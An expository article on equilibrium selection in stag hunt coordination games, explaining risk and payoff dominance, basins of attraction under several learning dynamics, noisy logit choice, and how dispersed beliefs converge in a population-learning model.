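# Equilibrium selection in coordination games: how starting beliefs and their spread decide between better and worse equilibria

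## Coordination games with a better and a worse equilibrium

In a coordination game, the participants gain by matching one another, and there is more than one way to match. Sometimes the ways are equally good, as with driving on the left or on the right, but often one is better than another. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives the examples of technologies that need a minimum number of users, currency attacks and bank runs. In a bank run, a depositor does best to leave her money in the bank if she expects the others to leave theirs, and to withdraw it if she expects a rush. Runs happen even though everyone prefers the outcome without one. Equilibrium selection is the study of which outcome a group will reach when several could sustain themselves.

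The standard example comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined a party of hunters waiting for a stag. If a hare passes within reach of one of them, he will leave his post to chase it. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's two-hunter version (*The Stag Hunt*, 2001), a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share in the stag is worth 4, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Skyrms found the same structure in two of David Hume's examples, two men rowing a boat and two neighbours draining a meadow they own in common.

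Formally, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result and already accounts for any dislike of risk, so a player who is unsure what will happen prefers the action with the highest expected payoff (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities). In the stag hunt, two players each choose stag (S) or hare (H) without seeing the other's choice.

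A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. With Skyrms's numbers, S is the best reply to S, since 4 is more than 3, and H is the best reply to H, since 3 is more than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomising, one where both players hunt stag (S,S) and one where both hunt hare (H,H). It is not an equilibrium for one to hunt stag and the other hare, because either player would gain by switching alone.

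*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) traces one argument for Nash equilibrium to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that exactly one way of playing were rational. Players who knew this would foresee each other's choices, and any player whose choice was not a best reply would have a reason to change it. A uniquely rational way of playing must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. This rules out the mismatched outcomes in the stag hunt but does not help in choosing between S,S and H,H.

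### Why rational players can end up with hares

Gold and Colman explain why two rational hunters who know the payoffs, and who each know this of the other, cannot conclude from this alone that they should hunt stag. Hunting stag is better for one hunter only if she expects the other to hunt stag, and he has a reason to do so only if he expects it of her. However far they carry this reasoning, each reason still depends on another expectation. The same reasoning supports hare equally well. She hunts hare because she expects him to, and she expects him to because she thinks he expects it of her. Neither hunter has made a mistake, and when both hunt hare, both expectations turn out to be right.

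Robert Aumann argued that talking beforehand need not help players reach the better equilibrium. In his stag hunt, both players get 9 if they both hunt stag and 7 if they both hunt hare, while a mismatch pays 8 to the hare hunter and 0 to the stag hunter. A player who means to hunt hare still wants the other to hunt stag, since that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. She would promise to hunt stag whatever she intended, so the promise carries no information. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the argument on students in Barcelona with three games of this pattern. Without messages, players chose the stag action only 35% of the time, and both players chose it in 19% of pairs. When one player in each pair sent a non-binding written message before choosing, 86% of pairs reached the better equilibrium. When the sender had to choose before writing the message,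 the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. Aumann's reasoning failed as a prediction for players who sent the message first, but the experiment supports the importance of expectations, since a non-binding message was enough to move most pairs to the better equilibrium.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included in their general theory of selection a principle that rational players choose the better equilibrium whenever there is one. Harsanyi later gave it up, persuaded by Aumann. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that the principle comes close to assuming that a group reasons as one person. They imagine a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the better equilibrium, but they suspect that many people would hesitate even after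 talking to the stranger. Gold and Colman defend a version of group reasoning in which each player asks "what should we do?" and then does her part. This leads to S,S, but it requires each player to be confident that the other reasons the same way, so it still depends on expectations about the other player.

The stricter definitions of equilibrium that game theorists developed in the 1970s and 1980s also don't rule out either outcome. They eliminate equilibria that break down under small mistakes or rest on implausible threats. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is worse off, and that strict equilibria survive all the established tests.

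### The threshold

If a player's choice depends on what she expects, it helps to know exactly how confident she must be to choose each action. We can write the payoffs of any symmetric game with two actions as follows.

| Own action | Other plays S | Other plays H |
|---|---|---|
| S | a | b |
| H | c | d |

The game is a stag hunt when a is greater than c (S is the best reply to S), d is greater than b (H is the best reply to H), and a is greater than d (both hunting stag beats both hunting hare). Let q be the probability that a player attaches to the other choosing S. Her expected payoffs are

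S: aq + b(1 − q)

H: cq + d(1 − q)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper shows that S is better by (a − c)q − (d − b)(1 − q). This difference grows as q grows, and it is zero at

q* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

S is the better reply above the threshold q*, and H is the better reply below it. A player loses a − c by abandoning S,S on her own and d − b by abandoning H,H on her own, so the threshold is high when the second loss is large relative to the first. In Aumann's game, the loss is 1 from S,S and 7 from H,H, so q* is 7/8. For the $10,000 bet, q* is 9/10.

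The threshold also marks a third Nash equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium. If each player chooses S with probability exactly q*, the other earns the same from S as from H and cannot gain by changing. The equilibrium is not strict, since a player who changes loses nothing either. It is also odd as a forecast, because a rise in the value of hares raises q*, so players in the mixed equilibrium hunt stag more often when hares become more attractive. It is useful as a dividing line. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) treats it this way for a large population whose members shift towards whichever action earns more. The share of stag hunters grows if it starts above the threshold and shrinks if it starts below.

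### Two games with opposite thresholds

The running examples are two versions of the stag hunt. The low-threshold game takes its payoffs from *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023), which studies how populations with differing beliefs learn to play. The high-threshold game is the same except that the payoff for hunting hare is one unit higher, whatever the other player does.

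| Own action | Low-threshold game: other plays S | Low-threshold game: other plays H | High-threshold game: other plays S | High-threshold game: other plays H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the low-threshold game, the expected payoff is 4q from S and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from H. These are equal at q* = 1/3. A player who thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hunt stag should therefore hunt stag herself, even though she sees a 60% chance of getting nothing.

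In the high-threshold game, S again yields 4q, and H yields 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. The two are equal when 3q = 2, so q* = 2/3. Players with estimates of 40% and 60% should both hunt hare. Adding half a unit to both hare payoffs, instead of a whole unit, would have put the threshold at 1/2.

The two games have the same deviation losses, but with the actions swapped. A player who deviates alone from S,S loses 2 in the low-threshold game and 1 in the high-threshold game. For H,H, the losses are 1 in the low-threshold game and 2 in the high-threshold game. S,S is still the better equilibrium in both games, giving each player 4, compared with 1 or 2 at H,H.

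Best replies depend only on the payoff difference between a player's own two actions. To find the better equilibrium, we have to compare payoffs across the two equilibria instead. In the low-threshold game, adding 4 to both payoffs a player can get when the other hunts hare raises the payoff for S against H to 4 and for H against H to 5. The gap between the actions is unchanged, so q* is still 1/3, but H,H is now the better equilibrium, with a payoff of 5 compared with 4 for S,S. Players who respond only to the difference between their own options would behave identically in both games, so the outcome of any process built on best replies alone does not depend on which equilibrium is better for the group.

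### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. S,S is payoff-dominant in both example games.

Risk dominance concerns how well an equilibrium holds up when players are unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply if the other player is equally likely to choose either action. S,S is therefore risk-dominant when the threshold q* is less than 1/2, and H,H is when q* is more than 1/2. Van Damme and Carlsson give an equivalent test: multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium, and pick the equilibrium with the larger product.

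| | Low-threshold game | High-threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| S against a fifty-fifty guess | 2 | 2 |
| H against a fifty-fifty guess | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Product of losses from leaving S,S | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Product of losses from leaving H,H | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | S,S | H,H |

Hu and colleagues call H,H the risk-dominant equilibrium of the low-threshold game, and repeat the label in a later version of the work, *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games*. The label is wrong by either test. This matters for reading their results because the better equilibrium in the game they studied is also the risk-dominant one.

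Gold and Colman object to the fifty-fifty guess, calling it a fallacy to reason from "I have no idea what the other will do" to equal probabilities and from there to a choice. If the reasoning were sound, the other player could follow it too, and each could then predict the other's choice with certainty, which contradicts the guess. The objection seems right about how rational players think, but it does less damage to risk dominance as a measure of how much doubt an equilibrium can bear. Dal Bó and colleagues use a finer measure of the same thing, the largest probability of the other choosing hare at which stag is still the better reply. That probability is 1 − q*, or 2/3 in the low-threshold game and 1/3 in the high-threshold game. They also give an example in which the threshold rises sharply while the payoff from S,S stays the same. Each player gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0 if both hunt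 hare, and a hare hunter facing a stag hunter loses 1. If a lone stag hunter also loses 1, the threshold is 1/3. If a lone stag hunter loses 100, the threshold is about 0.98, so a 2% chance of the other choosing hare is enough to make stag the worse choice.

In the high-threshold game, the two criteria thus favour different equilibria. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* uses the phrase "selection problem" for games of this sort, in which one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and another risk-dominant. The problem also arises when the criteria agree, as in the low-threshold game, where both favour S,S but H,H is still a strict equilibrium. If two players each think the other will hunt stag with probability one quarter, both will hunt hare, which is the best response to that belief, and seeing the other hunt hare will give neither a reason to switch.

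Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, separates the question of which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no player gains by breaking them alone, from the questions of how players come to an agreement and which one they are likely to settle on. The payoffs determine that S,S and H,H are both self-enforcing. They also determine how confident a player must be before stag is worth the risk, but not how confident she is when play begins or how her confidence changes as she watches what others do. This leaves open what decides which equilibrium the players reach.

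## How a learning rule turns a starting point into an equilibrium

One explanation is that players start from a habit or a guess, see how others behave, and adjust, rather than reasoning their way to an equilibrium. Where they end up then depends on where they start and how they adjust. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a learning process reaches it. Both equilibria of the stag hunt are stable, meaning that a population close to either one moves back to it, but we can infer little from this about which one a population will reach. Golman and Page (2009) point out in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* that a stable equilibrium can have an arbitrarily small basin.

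### Fictitious play, best-response dynamics and replicator dynamics

Suppose members of a large population meet at random in pairs to play the stag hunt, and let x be the share who hunt stag. A member's partner hunts stag with probability x, so S is the better reply when x is above q*. In both example games, the expected payoff to S minus that to H is 3(x − q*), which is 3x − 1 in the low-threshold game and 3x − 2 in the high-threshold game.

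In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players treat the record of past choices as a forecast and choose the best reply to it. Let x(t) be the share of stag choices in the first t rounds, and let b(t) be 1 if S is the best reply to that record and 0 if H is. The record then changes by

x(t + 1) = [t·x(t) + b(t)] / (t + 1).

Suppose the record has 4 stags in 10 rounds. In the low-threshold game, 0.4 is above 1/3, so players hunt stag, and the share of stags rises to 5/11, 6/12, 7/13 and on towards 1. In the high-threshold game, 0.4 is below 2/3, so players hunt hare, and the share falls to 4/11, 4/12, 4/13 and on towards 0.

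Best-response dynamics is a version in continuous time. At every moment, a small fraction of the population reconsiders and switches to the best reply to the current state, so

dx/dt = b(x) − x.

Subtracting x(t) from both sides of the fictitious play equation gives a change of [b(t) − x(t)]/(t + 1), which points in the same direction as the change in the best-response equation. The steps in fictitious play shrink as the record gets longer, because each new round has less weight in the average.

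Replicator dynamics comes from biology. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978 to describe how types with above-average fitness spread. It also describes people who compare results with each other and copy those who did better. An action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average payoff:

dx/dt = x(payoff of S − average payoff).

The average payoff is x times the payoff of S plus (1 − x) times the payoff of H. Substituting this in gives

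dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of S − payoff of H) = 3x(1 − x)(x − q*).

The factor x(1 − x) is small when almost everyone does the same thing, because there are few people of the other kind to copy or convert. It is zero when nobody uses an action, so that action can never spread.

Under all three rules, x rises when it is above q* and falls when it is below, so the rules lead to the same equilibrium from the same starting point, though they may take different amounts of time. S's basin is therefore the interval from q* to 1, which is 2/3 of the starting states in the low-threshold game and 1/3 in the high-threshold game. The rules also agree in every other symmetric game with two actions and a single population. In this setting, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin, because S is risk-dominant exactly when q* is below 1/2, which is also when its basin covers more than half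 of the starting states.

### Two populations that play each other

The rules no longer agree when hunters from one population meet hunters from another, such as two villages that share a forest. Let x be the share of stag hunters in the first village and y the share in the second. Each village's best reply depends on the other village's share. A starting state is now a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1.

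In the low-threshold game, both shares rise to 1 if both start above 1/3, and both fall to 0 if both start below it. If x starts below 1/3 and y above it, the first village sees many stag hunters across the forest and moves towards stag, while the second sees few and moves towards hare. The result then depends on which village crosses 1/3 first.

Under best-response dynamics, the equations in this region are dx/dt = 1 − x and dy/dt = −y. Since 1 − x and y shrink at the same proportional rate, the state moves in a straight line towards the corner (1, 0). If x reaches 1/3 while y is still above 1/3, both villages prefer stag and end at S,S. If y falls to 1/3 first, both end at H,H. The boundary between these outcomes lies on the line through (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 0), which has equation y = (1 − x)/2 and meets the left edge of the square at (0, 1/2). By symmetry, the boundary for starts with y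 below 1/3 and x above 1/3 runs from (1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 0).

H's basin is therefore the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0). The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3) cuts it into two triangles, each with a base of 1/2 and a height of 1/3, so its area is 2 × 1/12 = 1/6. If we draw both starting shares uniformly at random, the start falls in S's basin with probability 5/6.

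Under replicator dynamics, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 1).

Dividing one by the other removes time and lets us put all the x terms on one side:

(3x − 1)/[x(1 − x)] dx = (3y − 1)/[y(1 − y)] dy.

The fraction on the left equals 2/(1 − x) − 1/x, and the one on the right has the same form in y. Integrating both sides shows that the ratio of x(1 − x)² to y(1 − y)² never changes along a path. A path on the boundary between the two basins must end at the mixed equilibrium (1/3, 1/3), where the ratio is 1, so every point on the boundary satisfies

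x(1 − x)² = y(1 − y)².

Expanding and moving everything to one side gives

(x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 2x − 2y + 1) = 0.

The first factor is zero on the diagonal x = y, where the villages start alike and move together away from the mixed equilibrium. The second factor is zero when (1 − x − y)² = xy, and inside the square this requires

x + y + √(xy) = 1.

This is the boundary. It runs from (0, 1) through (1/3, 1/3) to (1, 0).

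Solving for y gives y = ½[2 − x − √(4x − 3x²)]. The area below this curve from x = 0 to x = 1 is 2/3 − 2√3π/27, or about 0.264. S's basin is the remaining area, about 0.736.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014) obtained the same two numbers by the same method in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. Their stag hunt pays 5 for S against S, 0 for S against H, 4 for H against S and 2 for H against H. The payoff difference between S and H is 3y − 2, as in the high-threshold game, so S's basin is about 0.264 in both games. The low-threshold game is the same with S and H swapped.

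| Share of starts that lead to S,S | Low-threshold game | High-threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| One population, any of the three rules | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Two populations, best-response dynamics | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Two populations, replicator dynamics | 0.736 | 0.264 |

The two rules disagree on about 10% of the starts. One such start, in the low-threshold game, has 10% stag hunters in the first village and 55% in the second. Under best-response dynamics, the first village changes fast because 90% of its members have a reason to switch, and the villages end at S,S (0.55 is above the line's value of 0.45). Under replicator dynamics, the first village has few stag hunters to imitate, so its share x grows at a rate of only about 0.06 while the second village's share y falls at about 0.17. The second village abandons stag before enough of the first has switched to it, and both end at H,H.

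### Basin size as a way to select an equilibrium

Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, favours the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction because a population whose initial state is uncertain is more likely to evolve to it. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, turn this idea into a criterion and compare it with two others, risk dominance and centroid dominance. An equilibrium is basin dominant if it has the largest basin under replicator dynamics, and centroid dominant if replicator dynamics reaches it from the centre of the state space, where every action is equally common. They prove that an equilibrium that is both risk dominant and centroid dominant is basin dominant, and that a basin-dominant equilibrium must be risk dominant, centroid dominant or both.

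In symmetric games such as the stag hunt, the three criteria agree. They can disagree when the two populations have different payoffs, because replicator dynamics depends on the scale of each population's payoffs and risk dominance does not. Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, makes this dependence explicit by including the ratio of the payoff scales as a factor in the two-population equations. Suppose the row population prefers action A when more than 60% of the column population plays A, and the column population prefers A when more than 30% of the row population does. A row player's losses from deviating alone at the A and B equilibria are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6. For a column player, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.3. Multiplying the two populations' figures gives 0.28 for A and 0.18 for B, so A is risk-dominant.

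Dividing all the column population's payoffs by a thousand changes no best reply, and A is still risk-dominant. But the column population now adjusts a thousand times more slowly, so the row population settles before the column population has moved. It settles on A only if more than 60% of the column population started out playing A, and the column population then follows. A's basin is therefore about 40% of the square. A start at the centre leads to B, so B is centroid-dominant even though A is risk-dominant.

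Adding players can also give the risk-dominant action the smaller basin of attraction. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives a symmetric three-player example. Panageas and Piliouras define risk dominance by basin size, which works only because their example is a symmetric game with two players and two actions.

Panageas and Piliouras also use basins to judge how well a game turns out on average. The price of anarchy, a common measure of the welfare lost to self-interested play, divides the welfare of the best outcome by that of the worst equilibrium. This can be very pessimistic if players rarely reach the worst equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras instead weight each equilibrium by the size of its basin and call the resulting ratio the average price of anarchy. They prove that in the games they study (congestion games with linear costs, and networks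 of coordination games) almost every start leads to a stable equilibrium, so unstable mixed equilibria get no weight.

They apply the measure to a coordination game in which both players get 1 for matching on one action, w for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. For w above 1, the best outcome gives each player w and the worst equilibrium, the mixed one, gives w/(1 + w). The ordinary price of anarchy is therefore w + 1, which grows without limit as w rises, while the average price of anarchy never exceeds about 1.21. This is encouraging, but the better equilibrium in these games is always risk-dominant, because its threshold, 1/(1 + w), is below one half. In the stag hunt, the better equilibrium may not be risk-dominant. With the replicator basins for two populations, the average payoff per player is 3.21 in the low-threshold game and 2.53 in the high-threshold game. The best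 payoff is 4 in both, so the average prices of anarchy are 1.25 and 1.58.

All of these figures assume that starting points are uniformly distributed. Panageas and Piliouras use this distribution to avoid assuming anything about players' initial beliefs, and they note that their method accepts any other. If the two villages share a history and always start with equal shares of stag hunters, S's basin in the low-threshold game is 2/3 instead of 0.74. If both villages always start near 20%, they always end at H,H, even though S,S has the larger basin. Basin size is a good guide to how much a population's starting state can vary before the outcome changes, but not to where populations start.

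The boundary is also hard to compute with more than two actions, because usually no conserved quantity describes all of it. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives a test that, when passed, guarantees that a given start leads to a given equilibrium. With two actions, the test identifies the entire basin and recovers the boundary above. With more actions, starts that pass still converge to that equilibrium, but so do some that fail. In random games, the test covered about two-thirds of the basin with three actions, a fifth with four, and a twentieth with five.

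### When two rules almost never agree

With three or more actions, the learning rule can matter even within a single population. Golman and Page give the example of a three-action game, used in experiments by Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl, in which best-response dynamics and replicator dynamics lead to different equilibria from only a small share of starting states. But they also prove that for any ε > 0, however small, there is a symmetric three-action game in which the two rules reach the same equilibrium from less than a fraction ε of starting states.

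Their proof uses the following payoffs, where N is a large number.

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Action 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone playing Action 1 is a strict equilibrium with a payoff of 1, and everyone playing Action 2 is a strict equilibrium with a payoff of 2. Action 3 always pays 0. Everyone playing Action 3 is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to Action 2 would earn 2.

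When N = 10 and a third of the population starts on each action, Action 1 earns about −3, Action 2 about −331, and Action 3 exactly 0. Action 3 is therefore the best reply.

Under best-response dynamics, people leave Actions 1 and 2 for Action 3 at the same proportional rate, however much the payoffs of Actions 1 and 2 differ. Action 1 keeps earning less than zero because Action 2 always has as many players. Only people playing Action 1 reduce the payoff of Action 2. Once their share falls below 2/N³, or 0.2%, Action 2 earns more than zero and becomes the best reply. The population then moves to Action 2 and stays there.

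Under replicator dynamics, an action's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average. The average payoff at the start is about −111, so Action 1 grows even though it earns −3. Action 2 earns far less than average and all but disappears. With almost nobody playing Action 2, Action 1 earns its own share minus a tenth of Action 3's share. This is more than Action 3's payoff of zero, so the population moves to Action 1.

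Golman and Page show that best-response dynamics leads to Action 2 whenever Actions 1 and 2 both start with shares above 1/N, and that replicator dynamics leads to Action 1 whenever Action 1 starts with a share above 1/N. Actions 1 and 2 both have shares above 1/N in (1 − 2/N)² of all starting points, so the two rules lead to different actions from at least 64% of starting points when N is 10 and at least 96% when N is 100.

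Disagreement on this scale needs an action that looks attractive at first and then fails. In Golman and Page's formal version, the overlap can vanish only if an equilibrium action is almost never the best reply at the start. Their original theorem was too broad, and an erratum limits it to equilibria that do better than any nearby state throughout a neighbourhood that does not shrink as N grows. The erratum also corrects a related theorem about wider classes of learning rules. The result that two rules can disagree almost everywhere still stands.

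Golman and Page concede that games with these payoffs are unlikely to arise in the real world. Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, gives a further reason not to generalise too far. She studies games with an unstable equilibrium in which every action is in use. If replicator dynamics moves away from that equilibrium in a direction that meets a certain condition, replicator and best-response dynamics both reach a pure equilibrium from every start in a sector of the state space around the unstable one. In her examples the two rules' basins have a large overlap, and in some they coincide exactly.

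Extra actions can also work in a group's favour. Castro (2023), in *Learning coordination through new actions*, gives one side of a two-population, two-action coordination game a third action. For a wide range of payoffs, every start in which all actions are in use then leads, under replicator dynamics, to the original equilibrium that this side prefers. Nobody plays the new action at the end.

A population that mixes two learning rules can end up at an equilibrium that neither rule would have reached alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn’t Add Up*, constructs a coordination game with five actions. Imitating only the best performers, which follows the same path as best-response dynamics, leads almost always to Action 2, while replicator dynamics leads almost always to Action 3. If everyone uses each rule some of the time, the population almost always ends on Action 4, even if one of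 the rules is used very rarely. This may be surprising, because *Preference graphs (2025)* notes that the long-run average of a replicator path closely approximates fictitious play. Golman explains that even a small change to the learning process can greatly affect which equilibrium the population reaches.

### Imitation and belief learning in stag hunts

In *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, Golman and Page (2009) compare how well two learning rules lead groups to cooperate. They call best-response dynamics individual learning and replicator dynamics cultural learning. When there is only one cooperative action, both rules lead to the same equilibrium from any given starting point, as in the example games. When there are several, such as hunting stags and hunting whales, cultural learning reaches each cooperative equilibrium from every starting point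 where individual learning does, and from others as well.

In one worked example, a safe action always pays 3. Each of two cooperative actions pays 1 plus 5 times the share of the population that uses it, so it pays more than the safe action when its share is above 2/5. Under best-response dynamics, the population ends up on whichever action is best at the start. At about 68% of starting points, at least one cooperative action has a share above 2/5, so the population ends up on a cooperative action. The other 32% lead to the safe action.

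Suppose 39% of players start on one cooperative action, 20% on another and 41% on the safe action, with initial payoffs of 2.95, 2 and 3 respectively. The safe action is the best reply, so best-response dynamics leads everyone to it. Under replicator dynamics, the first cooperative action grows because its payoff is above the average of 2.78, which the second cooperative action pulls down. The first action's share soon passes 40%, at which point it becomes the best action and takes over. The outcomes differ because replicator dynamics, a model of imitation, lets any action with an above-average payoff grow, while best-response dynamics moves players only to the best action.

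Golman and Page then add naive cooperative actions and a predatory action that exploits them. An example of predation is stealing livestock that neighbours agreed to guard together but left unguarded. If the gains from cooperation and predation both grow without limit, and those from predation grow faster, imitation leads to cooperation from almost every start, while best-response learning leads to the safe action from almost every start. Predation is tempting at first, but its payoff falls as people abandon the naive actions. By then, best-response learners have also abandoned the cooperative actions that would have worked.

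Imitation can also fail to reach the better equilibrium. If there are many cooperative actions and the safe action yields more than three times what a lone cooperator earns, both rules end on the safe action from almost every start, because too few people start on any one cooperative action. In the three-action game above, best-response dynamics, not imitation, finds the better equilibrium. Golman and Page conclude that neither rule finds the best equilibrium in every class of games.

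### Choosing with noise

So far, players who follow their beliefs have always chosen the better reply, even when it is better by a hair. Experimental subjects don't behave so sharply, and a small change to the rule makes it more realistic. In the logit rule, a player who believes that the other will hunt stag with probability q chooses S with probability

P(q) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × (payoff of S − payoff of H)]).

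Zhang describes the two extremes of the precision β. At zero, players have no information about the game and choose each action equally often. As β grows without limit, they always choose the best reply. In the low-threshold game, the payoff difference is 3q − 1, so a player with precision 10 hunts stag with probability 0.88 if their belief is 0.4 and 0.27 if it is 0.3.

Smooth fictitious play is fictitious play with this rule in place of the exact best reply. Consider a large population whose members have all seen the same history and so share one belief q. The share who hunt stag in the next round is P(q), and the belief moves towards it:

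q(t + 1) = [t·q(t) + P(q(t))] / (t + 1).

The belief rises when P(q) is above q and falls when P(q) is below q. It stays the same when P(q) = q, where the belief about others' choices matches the choices it produces. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, use it as a standalone method for selecting an equilibrium.

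In the low-threshold game at precision 10, the condition P(q) = q becomes

ln[q/(1 − q)] = 30q − 10.

This has three solutions. One is about 0.00005, almost H,H, and another is so close to 1 that it is practically S,S. The third, about 0.306, is the boundary between the two basins. A population with a shared belief of 0.32 should hunt hare, because 0.32 is below the threshold of 1/3. But at precision 10, about 40% of its members hunt stag anyway, more than the 32% they expected, so their belief rises and they end at S,S.

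The boundary shifts because a player at the threshold is indifferent and hunts stag half the time. In the low-threshold game, a population with a shared belief of 1/3 sees half its members hunt stag and becomes more optimistic, so the boundary lies below 1/3. In the high-threshold game, a population with a shared belief of 2/3 also sees half hunt stag, which is fewer than it expected, so it becomes less optimistic and the boundary lies above 2/3. Noise therefore enlarges the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium in both games.

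| Precision | Boundary, low-threshold game | Boundary, high-threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.235 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 0.306 | 0.694 |
| 20 | 0.321 | 0.679 |
| 100 | 0.331 | 0.669 |
| Exact best reply | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Below a precision of about 3.1, the low-threshold game has no equilibrium near H,H, and the population ends up mostly hunting stag whatever its starting belief. In the high-threshold game, the equilibrium near S,S disappears below the same precision. Above that precision, the starting belief decides the outcome. A single number can describe the starting point because everyone in the population shares the same belief. When beliefs differ, the share who hunt stag is no longer P of the average belief.

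## How dispersed beliefs change where a population ends up

Two populations play the low-threshold game at precision 10. In both, members on average put the chance that the other player will hunt stag at one half. Every member of the united population holds that belief, while in the divided population half the members are certain the other player will hunt stag and half are certain the other player will hunt hare. The logit rule gives 99% stag hunters in the united population and 50% in the divided one.

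Hu and colleagues motivate their model of learning with differing beliefs with a pair of cases like this. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) had earlier studied such populations in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, where agents see only the outcomes of their own matches, so their beliefs diverge. They gave conditions under which beliefs nevertheless become the same and the population behaves in the long run as if each role had a single representative agent. Their method follows the average and, as they acknowledged, gives no precise estimate of how the starting state matters, so it would not distinguish the united population from the divided one. Hu and colleagues instead follow the whole distribution of beliefs.

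### The model

The model is a network of large populations. Members of neighbouring populations meet in pairs to play a game, and nobody plays against a member of their own population. The stag hunt version has two populations, like the two villages that share a forest.

Each agent keeps a weight for every action of a neighbouring population. Her belief that a neighbour will hunt stag is the weight on stag divided by the sum of the weights. The weights initially sum to λ, which Hu and colleagues assume is the same for everyone. λ measures how many rounds of evidence the starting beliefs are worth. An agent with λ = 10 and a starting belief of 0.3 has a weight of 3 on stag and 7 on hare.

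In each round, agents choose by the logit rule and then observe the average play of the neighbouring population. They see this average rather than the choice of one partner. Hu and colleagues compare it to a published statistic, such as the average household income of a state. Each agent adds what she saw to her weights. If half of the neighbouring population hunted stag, the agent with weights of 3 and 7 now has 3.5 and 7.5, and her belief rises to 3.5/11, or about 0.32. In general,

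q(t + 1) = [(λ + t)·q(t) + x̄(t)] / (λ + t + 1),

where x̄(t) is the average probability of hunting stag in the neighbouring population. This is smooth fictitious play with λ rounds of imagined history before the first real one.

No single belief now describes the population, so the state is a density p(q, t), which gives the share of agents near each belief q at time t. In continuous time, an agent with belief q moves at speed (x̄ − q)/(λ + t + 1), and the density obeys

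∂p/∂t = −∂/∂q [p · (x̄ − q)/(λ + t + 1)].

This is a continuity equation, which physicists use for quantities such as mass that move around without appearing or vanishing. Here the quantity is agents, so the density near a belief of 0.4 rises only if more agents arrive there than leave. Hu and colleagues assume that the starting density is smooth and has no mass at beliefs of exactly 0 or 1. This strictly excludes both the united and the divided population, though smooth distributions can come arbitrarily close to either.

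The equation has no general solution, because x̄ depends on the beliefs of the neighboring population, which are also changing. But we can work out how the variance and the mean change without solving it.

### Why the differences disappear

Let m be the mean belief. Averaging the speed over all agents gives

dm/dt = (x̄ − m)/(λ + t + 1).

Subtracting this from the speed of an agent with belief q removes x̄, the only term that depends on the game:

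d(q − m)/dt = −(q − m)/(λ + t + 1).

Every agent's distance from the mean therefore shrinks at the same proportional rate, whatever the neighbouring population does. At time t, the distance is (λ + 1)/(λ + t + 1) times what it was at the start. The variance is the average squared distance, so

variance at time t = starting variance × [(λ + 1)/(λ + t + 1)]².

With λ = 10, the variance falls to a quarter of its starting value after 11 rounds and to a hundredth after 99. If agents update in whole rounds instead of continuously, the factor is λ/(λ + t), which is nearly the same unless λ is small.

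Hu and colleagues prove this for any network, any set of two-player games and any number of actions. Agents don't need an incentive to agree. Even when two populations have directly opposed interests, the agents within each population reach agreement, although the two populations may settle on different play.

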